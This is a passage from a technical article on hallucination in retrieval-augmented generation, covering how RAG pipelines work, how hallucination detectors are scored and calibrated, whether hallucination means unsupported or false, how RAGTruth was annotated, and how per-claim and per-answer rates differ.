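# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation: definition, detection and use as a target event for risk bounds

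## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how a detector is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for each question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from the fetched text. Customer-service chatbots and tools for searching a company's own files commonly work this way. A reader can in principle compare the answer with the fetched text. If the answer contains a statement that the text does not support, the system has hallucinated. A hallucination detector flags such answers. Any guarantee about how rarely a system hallucinates depends on how well the detector, or the people who label its test cases, can distinguish supported answers from hallucinated ones.

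In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system that combines two kinds of memory, the knowledge stored in a language model's weights during training and a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They trained the search and writing components together, whereas most systems now leave the language model unchanged and put the retrieved passages into its prompt.

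### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts its documents to plain text and splits them into passages, or chunks, of a workable size for search. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that using a fixed length is fast and predictable but can split a thought in the middle. Some newer methods have a language model choose the boundaries.

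Suppose a shop's refund policy has two sentences. The first lets customers request a refund within 30 days of purchase, and the second excludes sale items. If a passage boundary falls between them, a search may return the rule without its exception. Text can also disappear at this stage. The pipeline in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discarded passages of fewer than 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A passage containing only the sale exception would fall below that limit, and no later step could recover it.

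The system then indexes the passages so that it can search them. Sparse retrieval matches words, usually with a formula called BM25, and works well for names and product codes but misses paraphrases. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage and each question into a list of numbers, then ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. A question about "sending a coat back" can then match a passage that only mentions refunds. Tang and colleagues call combining the two methods a robust default, since they fail in different cases.

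When a question arrives, the system may first rewrite it. It then retrieves the top-ranked passages, often reorders them with a slower, more accurate model, and may trim them. The generation step can be very simple. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the pipeline joins the top five passages, places them below an instruction to answer from the context, adds the question, and has GPT-5 write at most 512 tokens. Only the wording of that instruction directs the model to base its answer on the passages, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

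Many systems also attach citations, and the practical pipeline outlined in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes one for each claim. A model can write citations as it generates the answer, which takes a single pass but relies on the model following the required format. Alternatively, a separate step can trace sources for the finished answer, which takes more computation. *C²-Cite* (2026) compares the two approaches. Because a cited passage may not support the statement, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) defines citation recall as the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations whose statement is fully supported and whose passage either supports the statement alone or is needed for that full support.

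The system described so far searches once and then answers. It cannot request missing information partway through, and *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) links this weakness to hallucination when the retrieved passages are insufficient. In agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search again, and with what query, before it answers.

### Why retrieval was expected to reduce invention

A language model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends. When a user asks about a client's files or yesterday's news, the model tends to produce a plausible answer anyway, and it cannot show where the answer came from. Retrieval was meant to supply the missing information as text that the operator can update and the reader can inspect.

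Lewis and colleagues tested whether changing the documents updates the system's answers. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked who held each one. With Wikipedia from the matching year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 holders and 68% of the 2018 holders. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, those figures fell to 12% and 4%, which shows that the answers followed the documents, even outdated ones.

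Human raters also found fewer errors with retrieval. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), expert annotators judged 100 chatbot responses. Without retrieval, 68.2% of responses contained a factual error, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% with retrieval, depending on the design. In one design, the share rose from 7.9% with five documents to 19.8% with 25. These models were small by present standards, so the size of the improvement may differ in current systems. These figures also measure factual error, and a response without factual errors can still go well beyond its documents.

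Retrieval can also make answers worse. In an experiment with GPT-3, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieval corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. Search quality largely explained the difference, as the top document contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of those made wrong.

The model still uses its memory when it has documents. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage because their aim was correct answers. Some of those answers may have followed from clues in the passages. The rest presumably came from memory, and they complicate checks for support because they are correct but the retrieved text does not back them.

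### The notation and the refund example

The question is q, the retrieved text in the prompt is D, and the answer is r. The label Y is 1 if r contains at least one claim that D does not support, and 0 otherwise; "support" needs its own definition. A detector takes r, usually with q and D, and returns a score S. A higher score indicates stronger suspicion that Y = 1, and the detector flags the answer when S exceeds a threshold. In an agentic system, D includes the passages from every search that are in the prompt when the model writes its final answer. D excludes the model's own intermediate notes, even if they are in the prompt, because they are not evidence.

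Let D be the shop's two-sentence policy. A customer asks how refunds work and whether a full-price coat bought on 1 March still qualifies on 20 March. The answer contains four claims.

| | Claim in the answer r | Relation to the policy D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can request a refund within 30 days of purchase. | Supported |
| 2 | You can also get a refund on sale items. | Contradicts D |
| 3 | The shop pays refunds to the card you used. | Absent from D, though true of this shop |
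| 4 | Your coat still qualifies on 20 March. | Follows from D by inference |

Y is 1 here, and either claim 2 or claim 3 alone would make it 1. Claim 3 counts because the policy does not mention cards, even though the shop does refund to the card. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give a similar example of an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is missing from the source but may be accurate.

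Claim 4, by contrast, is supported but can look unsupported, because the policy mentions neither the dates nor a coat. To verify the claim, a detector has to count 19 days, compare that with the 30-day limit, and recognize that a full-price coat is not a sale item. A detector that flags claim 4 and misses the two that should be flagged still gives the right verdict on the answer as a whole, so a score computed on whole answers will not show these errors.

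### Counting a detector's mistakes

Four counts describe a detector's verdicts on a labelled test set: the hallucinated answers it flags, those it misses, the sound answers it passes and those it wrongly flags. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked content that conflicted with the source text or lacked support in it. Of these answers, 943 contained such content and 1,732 did not. The table shows two of the detectors: pplx, which returns only a verdict and a probability, and gpt-6-sol, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The counts are derived from their published error rates.

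| Detector | Hallucinated, flagged | Hallucinated, missed | Supported, flagged | Supported, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 646 | 297 | 55 | 1,677 |
| gpt-6-sol | 887 | 56 | 498 | 1,234 |

The detection rate is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. It is 68.5% for pplx (646 of 943) and 94.1% for gpt-6-sol. The false alarm rate is the share of supported answers that the detector wrongly flags, which is 3.2% for pplx and 28.8% for gpt-6-sol. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported answers that the detector does not flag. It is 82.7% for both detectors, even though pplx misses more hallucinations and gpt-6-sol raises more false alarms. A hospital and a shop might choose different detectors, depending on which error matters more to them.

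Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. Of the 701 answers pplx flagged, 646 were hallucinated, a precision of 92.2%, compared with 64.0% for gpt-6-sol. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), which is 0.79 for pplx and 0.76 for gpt-6-sol. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is less reliable when one class is larger. On this collection, a detector that never flagged anything would be 64.7% accurate.

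Precision and F1 also depend on how common hallucinations are in the test set. If π is that share, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f).

In the RAGTruth sample π is about 35%. If it were 5%, with d and f unchanged, pplx would correctly flag about 34 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 30, so its precision would drop to 53%. gpt-6-sol would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 273, so its precision would drop to 15%. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of hallucinations than ordinary use. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classes in HaluEval, a common test set, are balanced, while real-world distributions are skewed. An F1 from such a set must be corrected for π before it is applied to a live system.

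The four counts hold only for one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but never reduces either. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the main measure in benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* (2026). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

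When a detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict, its AUROC can be calculated from the table. Among all pairs of one hallucinated and one supported answer, pplx flags only the hallucinated answer in 66.3% and gives both answers the same verdict in 32.7%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.663 + 0.163, or 0.83 after rounding, which equals the balanced accuracy. Using a detector's full range of scores breaks many of these ties and usually gives a different AUROC. AUROC does not depend on π, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a deployed detector uses one threshold at a time, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the false alarm rate an operator can tolerate.

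### When a score can serve as a probability

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Reading S = 0.8 as "an 80% chance of hallucination" requires the scores to also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of all answers that score 0.8 are hallucinated.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues compute it from the detector's confidence in its own verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, this confidence is S when the detector flags an answer and 1 − S when it does not. They sort the verdicts into ten bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (S − Y)² over all answers. Lower is better, and the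 score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation.

These measures can favor different detectors, as a made-up example shows. Suppose five of ten answers are hallucinated. Detector A gives every hallucinated answer 0.9 and every supported answer 0.8. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its calibration error is 0.45 and its Brier score is 0.325. Detector B gives all ten answers 0.5. It has a calibration error of zero and a better Brier score of 0.25, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its scores are the same for hallucinated and supported answers. With a threshold of 0.85, Detector A is more useful because it separates the two groups without error.

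Real detectors show the same split between calibration and discrimination, but in a milder form. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, hardly better than chance. Another method had a higher AUROC of 0.638 but an ECE of 0.372. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a detector can identify hallucinations.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A function fitted to labelled examples can map raw scores to observed frequencies. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends as the simplest method and often the most effective, divides a network's raw output by one fitted constant before converting it to a probability. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Neither method can rank a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, so neither does much to improve discrimination.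 *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression cut its system's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, while a measure of how well the scores separated good answers from bad barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

Without such repair, detectors tend to report probabilities that are too confident. Across five kinds of hallucination, Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its mistaken ones. Among the five other detectors, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of detector only 15%, so a correction fitted on one dataset may fail on another. Conformal thresholds do not need calibrated probabilities because they rely on the ranks of scores, but they too require labelled examples that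 resemble future cases.

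## Defining the event: unsupported by the retrieved text or false

An annotator who marks an answer as hallucinated may mean that the retrieved text does not support it, or that it is false. The two judgments often agree, but an answer can be true without support, or supported but false because it repeats an error in the retrieved text. A detection rate or risk bound computed from the labels applies to whichever event the annotators meant.

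### Support and truth

A claim can be true or false whether or not the retrieved text D supports it, because support depends only on the claim and D, while truth depends on the world. The shop's refund policy can illustrate all four combinations.

| | True of the shop | False of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by D | "You can request a refund within 30 days," while the policy is current | The same sentence after the shop has cut the period to 14 days, if the search still returns the old policy |
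| Not supported by D | "The shop pays refunds to the card you used" | "You can also get a refund on sale items" |

A definition based on support counts the bottom row as hallucination, while one based on truth counts the right-hand column. They therefore give different results for the card refund, which is true but unsupported, and for the old policy, which supports a false claim.

Research on RAG mostly defines hallucination as content that the retrieved text does not support. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts information that the passages do not mention, such as the name of a local officer, as hallucination even if it may be true. It argues that models often get detailed facts wrong when relying on memory, partly because that memory is out of date. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule and adds that some answers vary, such as whether a subscription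 includes priority email support, which depends on the plan and changes over time. The company's documents should therefore be the authority, and an auditor can then verify every claim by reading them.

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) holds that a correct statement is not a hallucination just because the retrieved passages omit it, and that finding false claims matters more for fact-checking than finding unsupported ones. Some papers keep both meanings of hallucination and name them separately. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) calls an answer that is inconsistent with its context a "faithfulness hallucination" and one inconsistent with the facts a "factuality hallucination".

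Confusing the two events produces measurable errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied question answering without retrieved documents, where the usual target is truth. Benchmarks for this task often label answers automatically by comparing them with a short reference answer, which penalises correct details that the reference lacks. The researchers had a person label 900 answers for truth and compared those labels with the verdicts of seven LLM judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the person when prompted to assess factual correctness instead of support by the reference, and false alarms made up a smaller share of the errors. The researchers do not extend their criticism to RAG, where they accept that support is often the right target.

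The support definition suits a RAG system because the annotator needs only the question, the retrieved text and the answer. To judge truth, the annotator would also have to find out how the shop pays refunds. But an annotator who checks only for support won't notice that the policy is old, so an operator who wants protection against outdated or mistaken documents has to check the documents separately.

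### FRANQ: estimating truth with the help of support

Fadeeva and colleagues built a method called FRANQ that estimates whether a claim is true, but treats supported and unsupported claims differently. It starts from an identity of probability:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported).

The vertical bar means "given that the claim is". P(true | supported) can be below 1 because a passage may be wrong or the model may pick a name from it that does not answer the question.

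AlignScore, an existing model that scores how well a text supports a claim, provides P(supported). For a supported claim in a long answer, FRANQ uses the probability that the language model assigned to the claim's words while generating them. For an unsupported claim, it removes the passages from the prompt and recomputes the probability of the same words, to measure how probable they are from the model's memory alone. In the main version, isotonic regression then converts each score into a probability that the claim is true, with one curve fitted on supported claims and another on unsupported ones. For short answers, FRANQ replaces both scores with measures of how much repeated answers to the same question vary.

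As a hypothetical example, suppose the card-refund claim has a 0.1 probability of being supported, and a probability of being true of 0.95 if supported and 0.8 if not. FRANQ would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815, so it would probably not flag the claim, whereas a support detector should.

To test the method on long answers, the researchers needed claims labelled for both support and truth. They took 44 difficult questions from RAGTruth and added 32 technical how-to questions. Four small language models answered each question with three Wikipedia passages in the prompt. GPT-4o-search, a language model with web access, then gave every claim both labels. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people rechecked all the claims in those two groups.

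In the set of answers from Llama 3B, 62.6% of the claims were unsupported and 91.0% were true, so at least 53.6% (62.6 + 91.0 − 100) must have been both. That share is unusually high because the prompt instructed the models to draw half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. A system instructed to use only its documents should produce far fewer such claims.

Two people independently labelled 100 of these claims. They gave the same truth label to 87 and the same support label to 78, but most of the claims were true, so they could often agree on truth by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was similar, at 0.55 for truth and 0.59 for support, where 1 is perfect.

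A score that detects unsupported claims can be useless for detecting false ones. On the Llama 3B claims, AlignScore separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.856. Among the unsupported claims, its AUROC for separating true from false was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, while the score based on the model's memory reached 0.667.

FRANQ's advantage is less consistent. The main measure was the area under the curve of precision against detection rate for false claims. About 6% of the claims were false, so a random score would get roughly 0.06. On long answers, the main version of FRANQ scored 0.140 on Llama 3B, against 0.124 for the best competing method, but a simpler method beat it on two of the four models (0.102 against 0.081 on Llama 8B, and 0.112 against 0.090 on Gemma 4B). On short answers, FRANQ had the best average for all four models, but by only 0.002 to 0.022.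 Even the best score on long answers is low, so an operator who used any of these methods to catch false claims would have to accept many misses or many false alarms.

A further experiment tested claims that are supported by the retrieved text but false. The researchers had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as changed dates or names, into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore alone then did not help decide which answers to reject. FRANQ still helped once the researchers also applied its memory-based score to supported claims, because the model's memory sometimes conflicted with the altered passage. This would not work for a private refund policy that was not in the model's training data.

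### Contradictions and unsupported additions

An unsupported claim is a contradiction if it cannot be true when D is true, and an addition if D neither implies it nor rules it out. In the refund example, the claim about sale items is a contradiction and the one about cards is an addition. The terms for these, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination respectively, became standard in research on summarisation.

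Neither label shows whether the claim is true. If the shop has cut its refund period to 14 days, the claim "within 14 days" is correct even though it contradicts the old policy in the retrieved text.

Some definitions count only contradictions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone measuring hallucination should first name a reference world, meaning the source used to judge what is true, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown in that world, and only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination. In the paper's example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world, so whether it is a hallucination depends on which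 source takes precedence.

If D is the only reference world, the card refund is classed as unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. This works poorly for a customer-service system, because an invented refund method would also be classed as unknown, and the customer could not tell it from the real one.

Even when the event includes both unsupported additions and contradictions, an overall detection rate can hide poor detection of one kind. *RAGTruth* marks the exact words at fault. In the question-answering portion that *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) analysed, contradictions made up only 7% of the marked characters. Across question answering and summaries, the paper's detector found 76% of the characters in obvious additions but only 16% of those in obvious contradictions. The paper suggests that additions stand out because they often contain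 information that appears nowhere in the input. A contradiction may change only one word of the passage.

### How RAGTruth's annotators labelled answers

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses by six language models to 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions using three passages per question, summarised news articles, or described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Annotators looked for errors the models had made without being asked to. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the question-answering part of HaluEval consists of wrong answers that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote on request.

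Niu and colleagues call contradictions "conflicts" and additions "baseless information", and they divide each into evident and subtle cases. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
| Subtle conflict | Finding a table is a hassle because the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
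| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, is easy to verify. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often through one substituted term. Evident baseless information is a made-up detail, whereas the subtle form extends the source with inferred details, opinions or common assumptions. The boundary between evident and subtle is not always clear. In one example of subtle baseless information, a review praises a bar's happy hour and the generated text says it runs daily from 4 to 7 pm, which looks as concrete as the invented delivery service.

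*RAGTruth*'s annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Each saw the source and all six responses on one page, highlighted the unsupported words and chose a label. Two annotators labelled every response independently, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on whether a response contained unsupported words for 91.8% of responses, but they agreed on only 78.8% of the highlighted spans. Users of *RAGTruth* commonly label a whole response as hallucinated if it contains any highlighted span, whatever its type, as *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does.

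Two extra tags record debatable decisions. The tag "implicit_true" marks unsupported content that may be true. It covers 13% of all highlighted spans and 29% of those in question answering. The tag "due_to_null" marks claims based on an empty field in structured data. For example, if the field for outdoor seating was empty and the model wrote that there was none, the annotators counted a hallucination, because they took an empty field to mean "unknown". This convention accounts for 209 of the 354 spans highlighted in GPT-4's restaurant descriptions, so reading an empty field as "no" would reduce GPT-4's error count on that task by more than half.

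Annotators who agree closely can also miss hallucinations, since both can overlook the same words. Yu and colleagues report that a second annotation of 408 responses, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of highlighted spans from 86 to 865. They then relabelled the 2,675 responses in *RAGTruth*'s test set and found 1.68 times more hallucination cases. Their procedure may have influenced that figure, because two of the researchers reviewed only the 1,546 responses where a language model disagreed with the original label, apart from a check of 70 others. Some of the increase probably comes from hallucinations that the original annotators missed, and some may come from a stricter reading of "support".

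### Hard cases

Suppose an answer about the shop's Paris branch adds that Paris is the capital of France. *RAGTruth* would count this as an unsupported addition but tag it as possibly true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, has a separate "benign" label, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes as information that is absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. Treating such additions as benign spares users pointless warnings, but annotators then have to agree on what counts as common knowledge. *FaithBench* reports low agreement on this label and on its "questionable" label for unclear cases.

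An annotator looking for matching words would reject the claim that the coat still qualifies on 20 March, because it must be inferred. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a better test, which counts a claim as supported if a generic reader would agree that it is true "according to the given" document. Yu and colleagues likewise accept a claim about extending a free trial that follows only from three sentences read together. *RAGTruth* is less clear about inference. Its definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details", but its prompt for LLM judges exempts whatever they can infer from the passages.

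These positions are compatible if an inference has to be certain. The coat must qualify if the policy is accurate, but the onions in the recipe could be raw. In a borderline example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the passage says that most of the chestnuts ripen within a 10-to-30-day period, and the answer calls this period the best time to harvest. That is a sensible guess, but the passage does not make it certain. AlignScore gave the claim 0.61.

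Rounding is often harmless, but it can change what the customer should do. An answer that turns "30 days" into "about a month" gives a fair general picture of the policy. But for a coat bought on 1 March, 30 days end on 31 March and a month ends on 1 April, so a customer who came on 1 April would be too late. A strict annotator would call "a month" a contradiction, while a lenient one would accept it as ordinary speech. *RAGTruth* tends to be strict with numbers. In one example, an answer recommends ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures" when the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks, and *RAGTruth* labels this an evident conflict. It also matters whether the answer marks the figure as approximate, so an annotator who splits an answer into claims should keep words such as "about".

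When one retrieved page allows 30 days and another allows 14, the first supports the claim "within 30 days" and the second contradicts it. An annotator may accept the claim because one supporting passage is enough, or reject it because another passage contradicts it. Classical logic does not help, because everything follows from contradictory premises, so every claim would count as supported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would require a stated policy, for instance that the newest page wins. If D gives no such rule, a cautious answer would report both periods, which D supports. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) distinguishes this situation from a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. The support definition resolves that second kind of conflict, because memory is not evidence.

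An answer based on an outdated document is easier to classify if the document gives no sign of its age. The answer "within 30 days" is then supported but false, so it counts as a hallucination under the truth definition but not under the support definition. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia from the wrong year produced errors of this type. Classification is harder if the page is dated 2020 and the answer claims that the rule applies "today". A lenient annotator would treat the page as current, as readers of a company website do. A strict annotator would object that a page from 2020 cannot support a claim about the present, and this objection is strongest when the question asks about a recent change.

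An answer can also mislead through what it leaves out. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat from the sale, and the system replies, "You can request a refund within 30 days of purchase." The policy contains that rule, so an annotator who judges each sentence alone would mark the reply as supported. But as an answer to her question, it implies that she can return the coat, which the policy does not allow. If she had asked about the refund period instead, the same reply would be incomplete, which an operator may want to measure, but it would contain no unsupported claim.

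The last difficulty is that a refusal can still contain an unsupported claim. *RAGTruth*'s prompt gave the models a fixed sentence for questions that the passages could not answer, "Unable to answer based on given passages," which makes no claim about the shop. But suppose a customer asks why the shop stopped paying refunds to cards, and the system replies, "The policy does not explain why the shop stopped paying refunds to cards." Annotators would disagree about whether this is a proper refusal. It is better to label it unsupported, because it confirms a change that the policy never mentions, and the customer would leave believing that the change happened. Liu, Gangal and colleagues judge a similar case the same way. Their question places the fictional country of Freedonia above New York, and the retrieved page describes Freedonia as fictional. They count the model's statement that Freedonia's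 capital lies on the east coast as false, even though the location came from the question.

### A definition that two annotators can apply

Y is 1 if the answer r contains at least one claim that a careful reader, with only the question q and the retrieved text D, could not affirm as true according to D. Otherwise Y is 0. Annotators apply these rules:

1. Treat D as the only evidence and assume that it is accurate. Accept what the question tells you about the asker's own situation, such as the date of a purchase, but nothing that it takes for granted about the subject of D.
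2. List every claim in the answer, with its qualifiers. Include anything that a sentence presupposes and anything that it plainly conveys as a reply to q. Leave out greetings, offers of help and bare statements that the system cannot answer. A statement about what D contains is a claim, and you check it against D.
3. Mark a claim as supported if D states it or makes it certain. To get from D to the claim, you may use arithmetic, the calendar and the meanings of words, but no other outside knowledge.
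4. Accept a rounded number only if the answer presents it as approximate and the rounding makes no difference to what the asker should do.
5. If passages disagree and D does not indicate which one prevails, accept only claims that report the disagreement.
6. Take an undated document as current. If D shows its date and the question concerns a later change, accept only claims about the situation at that date.
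7. Mark each unsupported claim as a contradiction if D rules it out, and otherwise as an unsupported addition. If you know whether the claim is true, record that separately, without changing Y.

Under these rules, the claim that the coat still qualifies on 20 March is supported. The claims about the card refund, the capital of France and the confirmed end of card refunds are unsupported additions. Annotators would still sometimes disagree about what a reply "plainly conveys" or what rounding changes. Having them label a few hundred answers independently and discuss every disagreement would show which rules need more examples.

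The third rule is deliberately strict about common knowledge. It labels some harmless answers as hallucinated so that annotators do not have to argue about what everyone knows. The definition also treats an answer with one bad claim the same as an answer with ten. Hu and colleagues instead let the operator choose what share of an answer's fragments must be bad before the whole answer counts as hallucinated. Under that approach, a long answer with one wrong sentence about sale items and twenty correct ones could still pass. Under the stricter definition, longer answers are more likely to be labeled hallucinated because they have more chances to include a bad claim.

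Severity does not affect the count either, so an unneeded remark about Paris counts the same as a false promise of a refund. Because kind and truth are recorded separately, an operator can later recount under a looser definition, such as one that excludes additions known to be true, without relabelling the answers. But a risk bound calibrated on the original labels would not apply to the new count, so the operator would have to recalculate it.

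## What is counted and how often it happens

Y describes a whole answer, but many published hallucination rates are per claim, sentence or citation. The same answers can have a rate of 3% by one count and 26% by another. Studies also differ in whether the denominator includes questions the system declined to answer and claims that nobody could check.

### From claims to answers

Suppose a share p of all claims is unsupported. If errors occur independently, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one of them is

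1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, so 26% of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. If the chance per claim is 11%, the share rises to 69%.

| Number of claims | At least one unsupported, if p = 3% | At least one unsupported, if p = 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
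| 5 | 14% | 44% |
| 10 | 26% | 69% |
| 20 | 46% | 90% |
| 30 | 60% | 97% |

The last row also applies to a conversation of three answers with ten claims each.

In practice errors tend to cluster, because one cause can produce several errors. If the search misses the refund policy, every statement about refunds may lack support. If the model wrongly assumes that sale items are refundable, it may also invent a deadline and a payment method for those refunds. For a given claim rate, clustering leaves more answers free of errors. Suppose a shop's search fails on one question in ten, 30% of the claims in the affected answers are unsupported, and the other answers have no errors. The claim rate is still 3%, but just under 10% of ten-claim answers contain an error. If we don't know how errors cluster, the answer rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every claim in a bad answer is unsupported, to 30%,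 if each bad answer has one unsupported claim.

For Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, the formula overestimates how many contain at least one unsupported claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The average overview had 13 claims, so if errors were independent, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. The actual share was 58%. Some of the difference is due to variation in overview length, which lowers the share even without clustering. But 205 overviews had more unsupported claims than supported ones, and only one or two would if errors were independent and every overview had 13 claims.

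The formula is also inaccurate in reverse. If we assume independence, the 58% implies a claim rate of about 6%, little more than half the measured rate.

Changing the unit can also make similar findings look contradictory. Oumi, a startup that makes a hallucination detector, reported that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their cited sources did not support. This is close to the 58% of overviews in Xu and colleagues' data, although it sounds much worse than one claim in nine. Researchers can confuse the units too. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a 2025 evaluation of seven models found that 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, while the figure for individual statements was about 30% for GPT-4o with web search. Xu and colleagues appear to describe the same evaluation, but they apply the 50–90% figure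 to statements rather than to responses.

The denominator of a hallucination rate can exclude correct answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, scores correctness rather than support and reports a "hallucination rate" of 85.53% for GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* explains that this is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly wrong and declined answers. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 34 wrong and declined 6 would have a rate of 85%, although it got only 34% of the questions wrong.

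### Cited pages and retrieved text

Y depends on all of D, but an outside auditor usually sees only the pages that the answer cites. Suppose a shop's system retrieves both its refund policy and its delivery page, correctly says that refunds are available for 30 days, but cites the delivery page. The citation is wrong, but the answer is not a hallucination because the refund policy, which is in D, supports it.

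*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in each response with the pages it cited and with the other search results. Cited pages supported most of the claims that had any support. However, a substantial fraction of these claims were supported by a page that the response cited for something else, and others by a search result that it never cited. An auditor who checked each claim only against its own citation would mark both groups as unsupported.

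An auditor can also count a claim as supported when D did not contain it. This can happen when the system puts only one passage of a page into the prompt, the auditor reads the whole page, and the model guesses a detail that appears elsewhere on the page. A rate based on cited pages can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for Y.

Sometimes a model answers without retrieving any text. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 mental health queries to each of three models through their APIs. One of them, gpt-5.4-mini, searched the web for only 50.3% of its queries. Its responses to the other queries averaged over 1,300 characters. D is empty for those responses, so practically every factual claim in them is unsupported, but an audit that checks only cited claims omits these claims.

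### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because its source does not exist or does not support the claim. LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, blurred this difference in 2024 when it advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A linked citation can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the sentence it follows.

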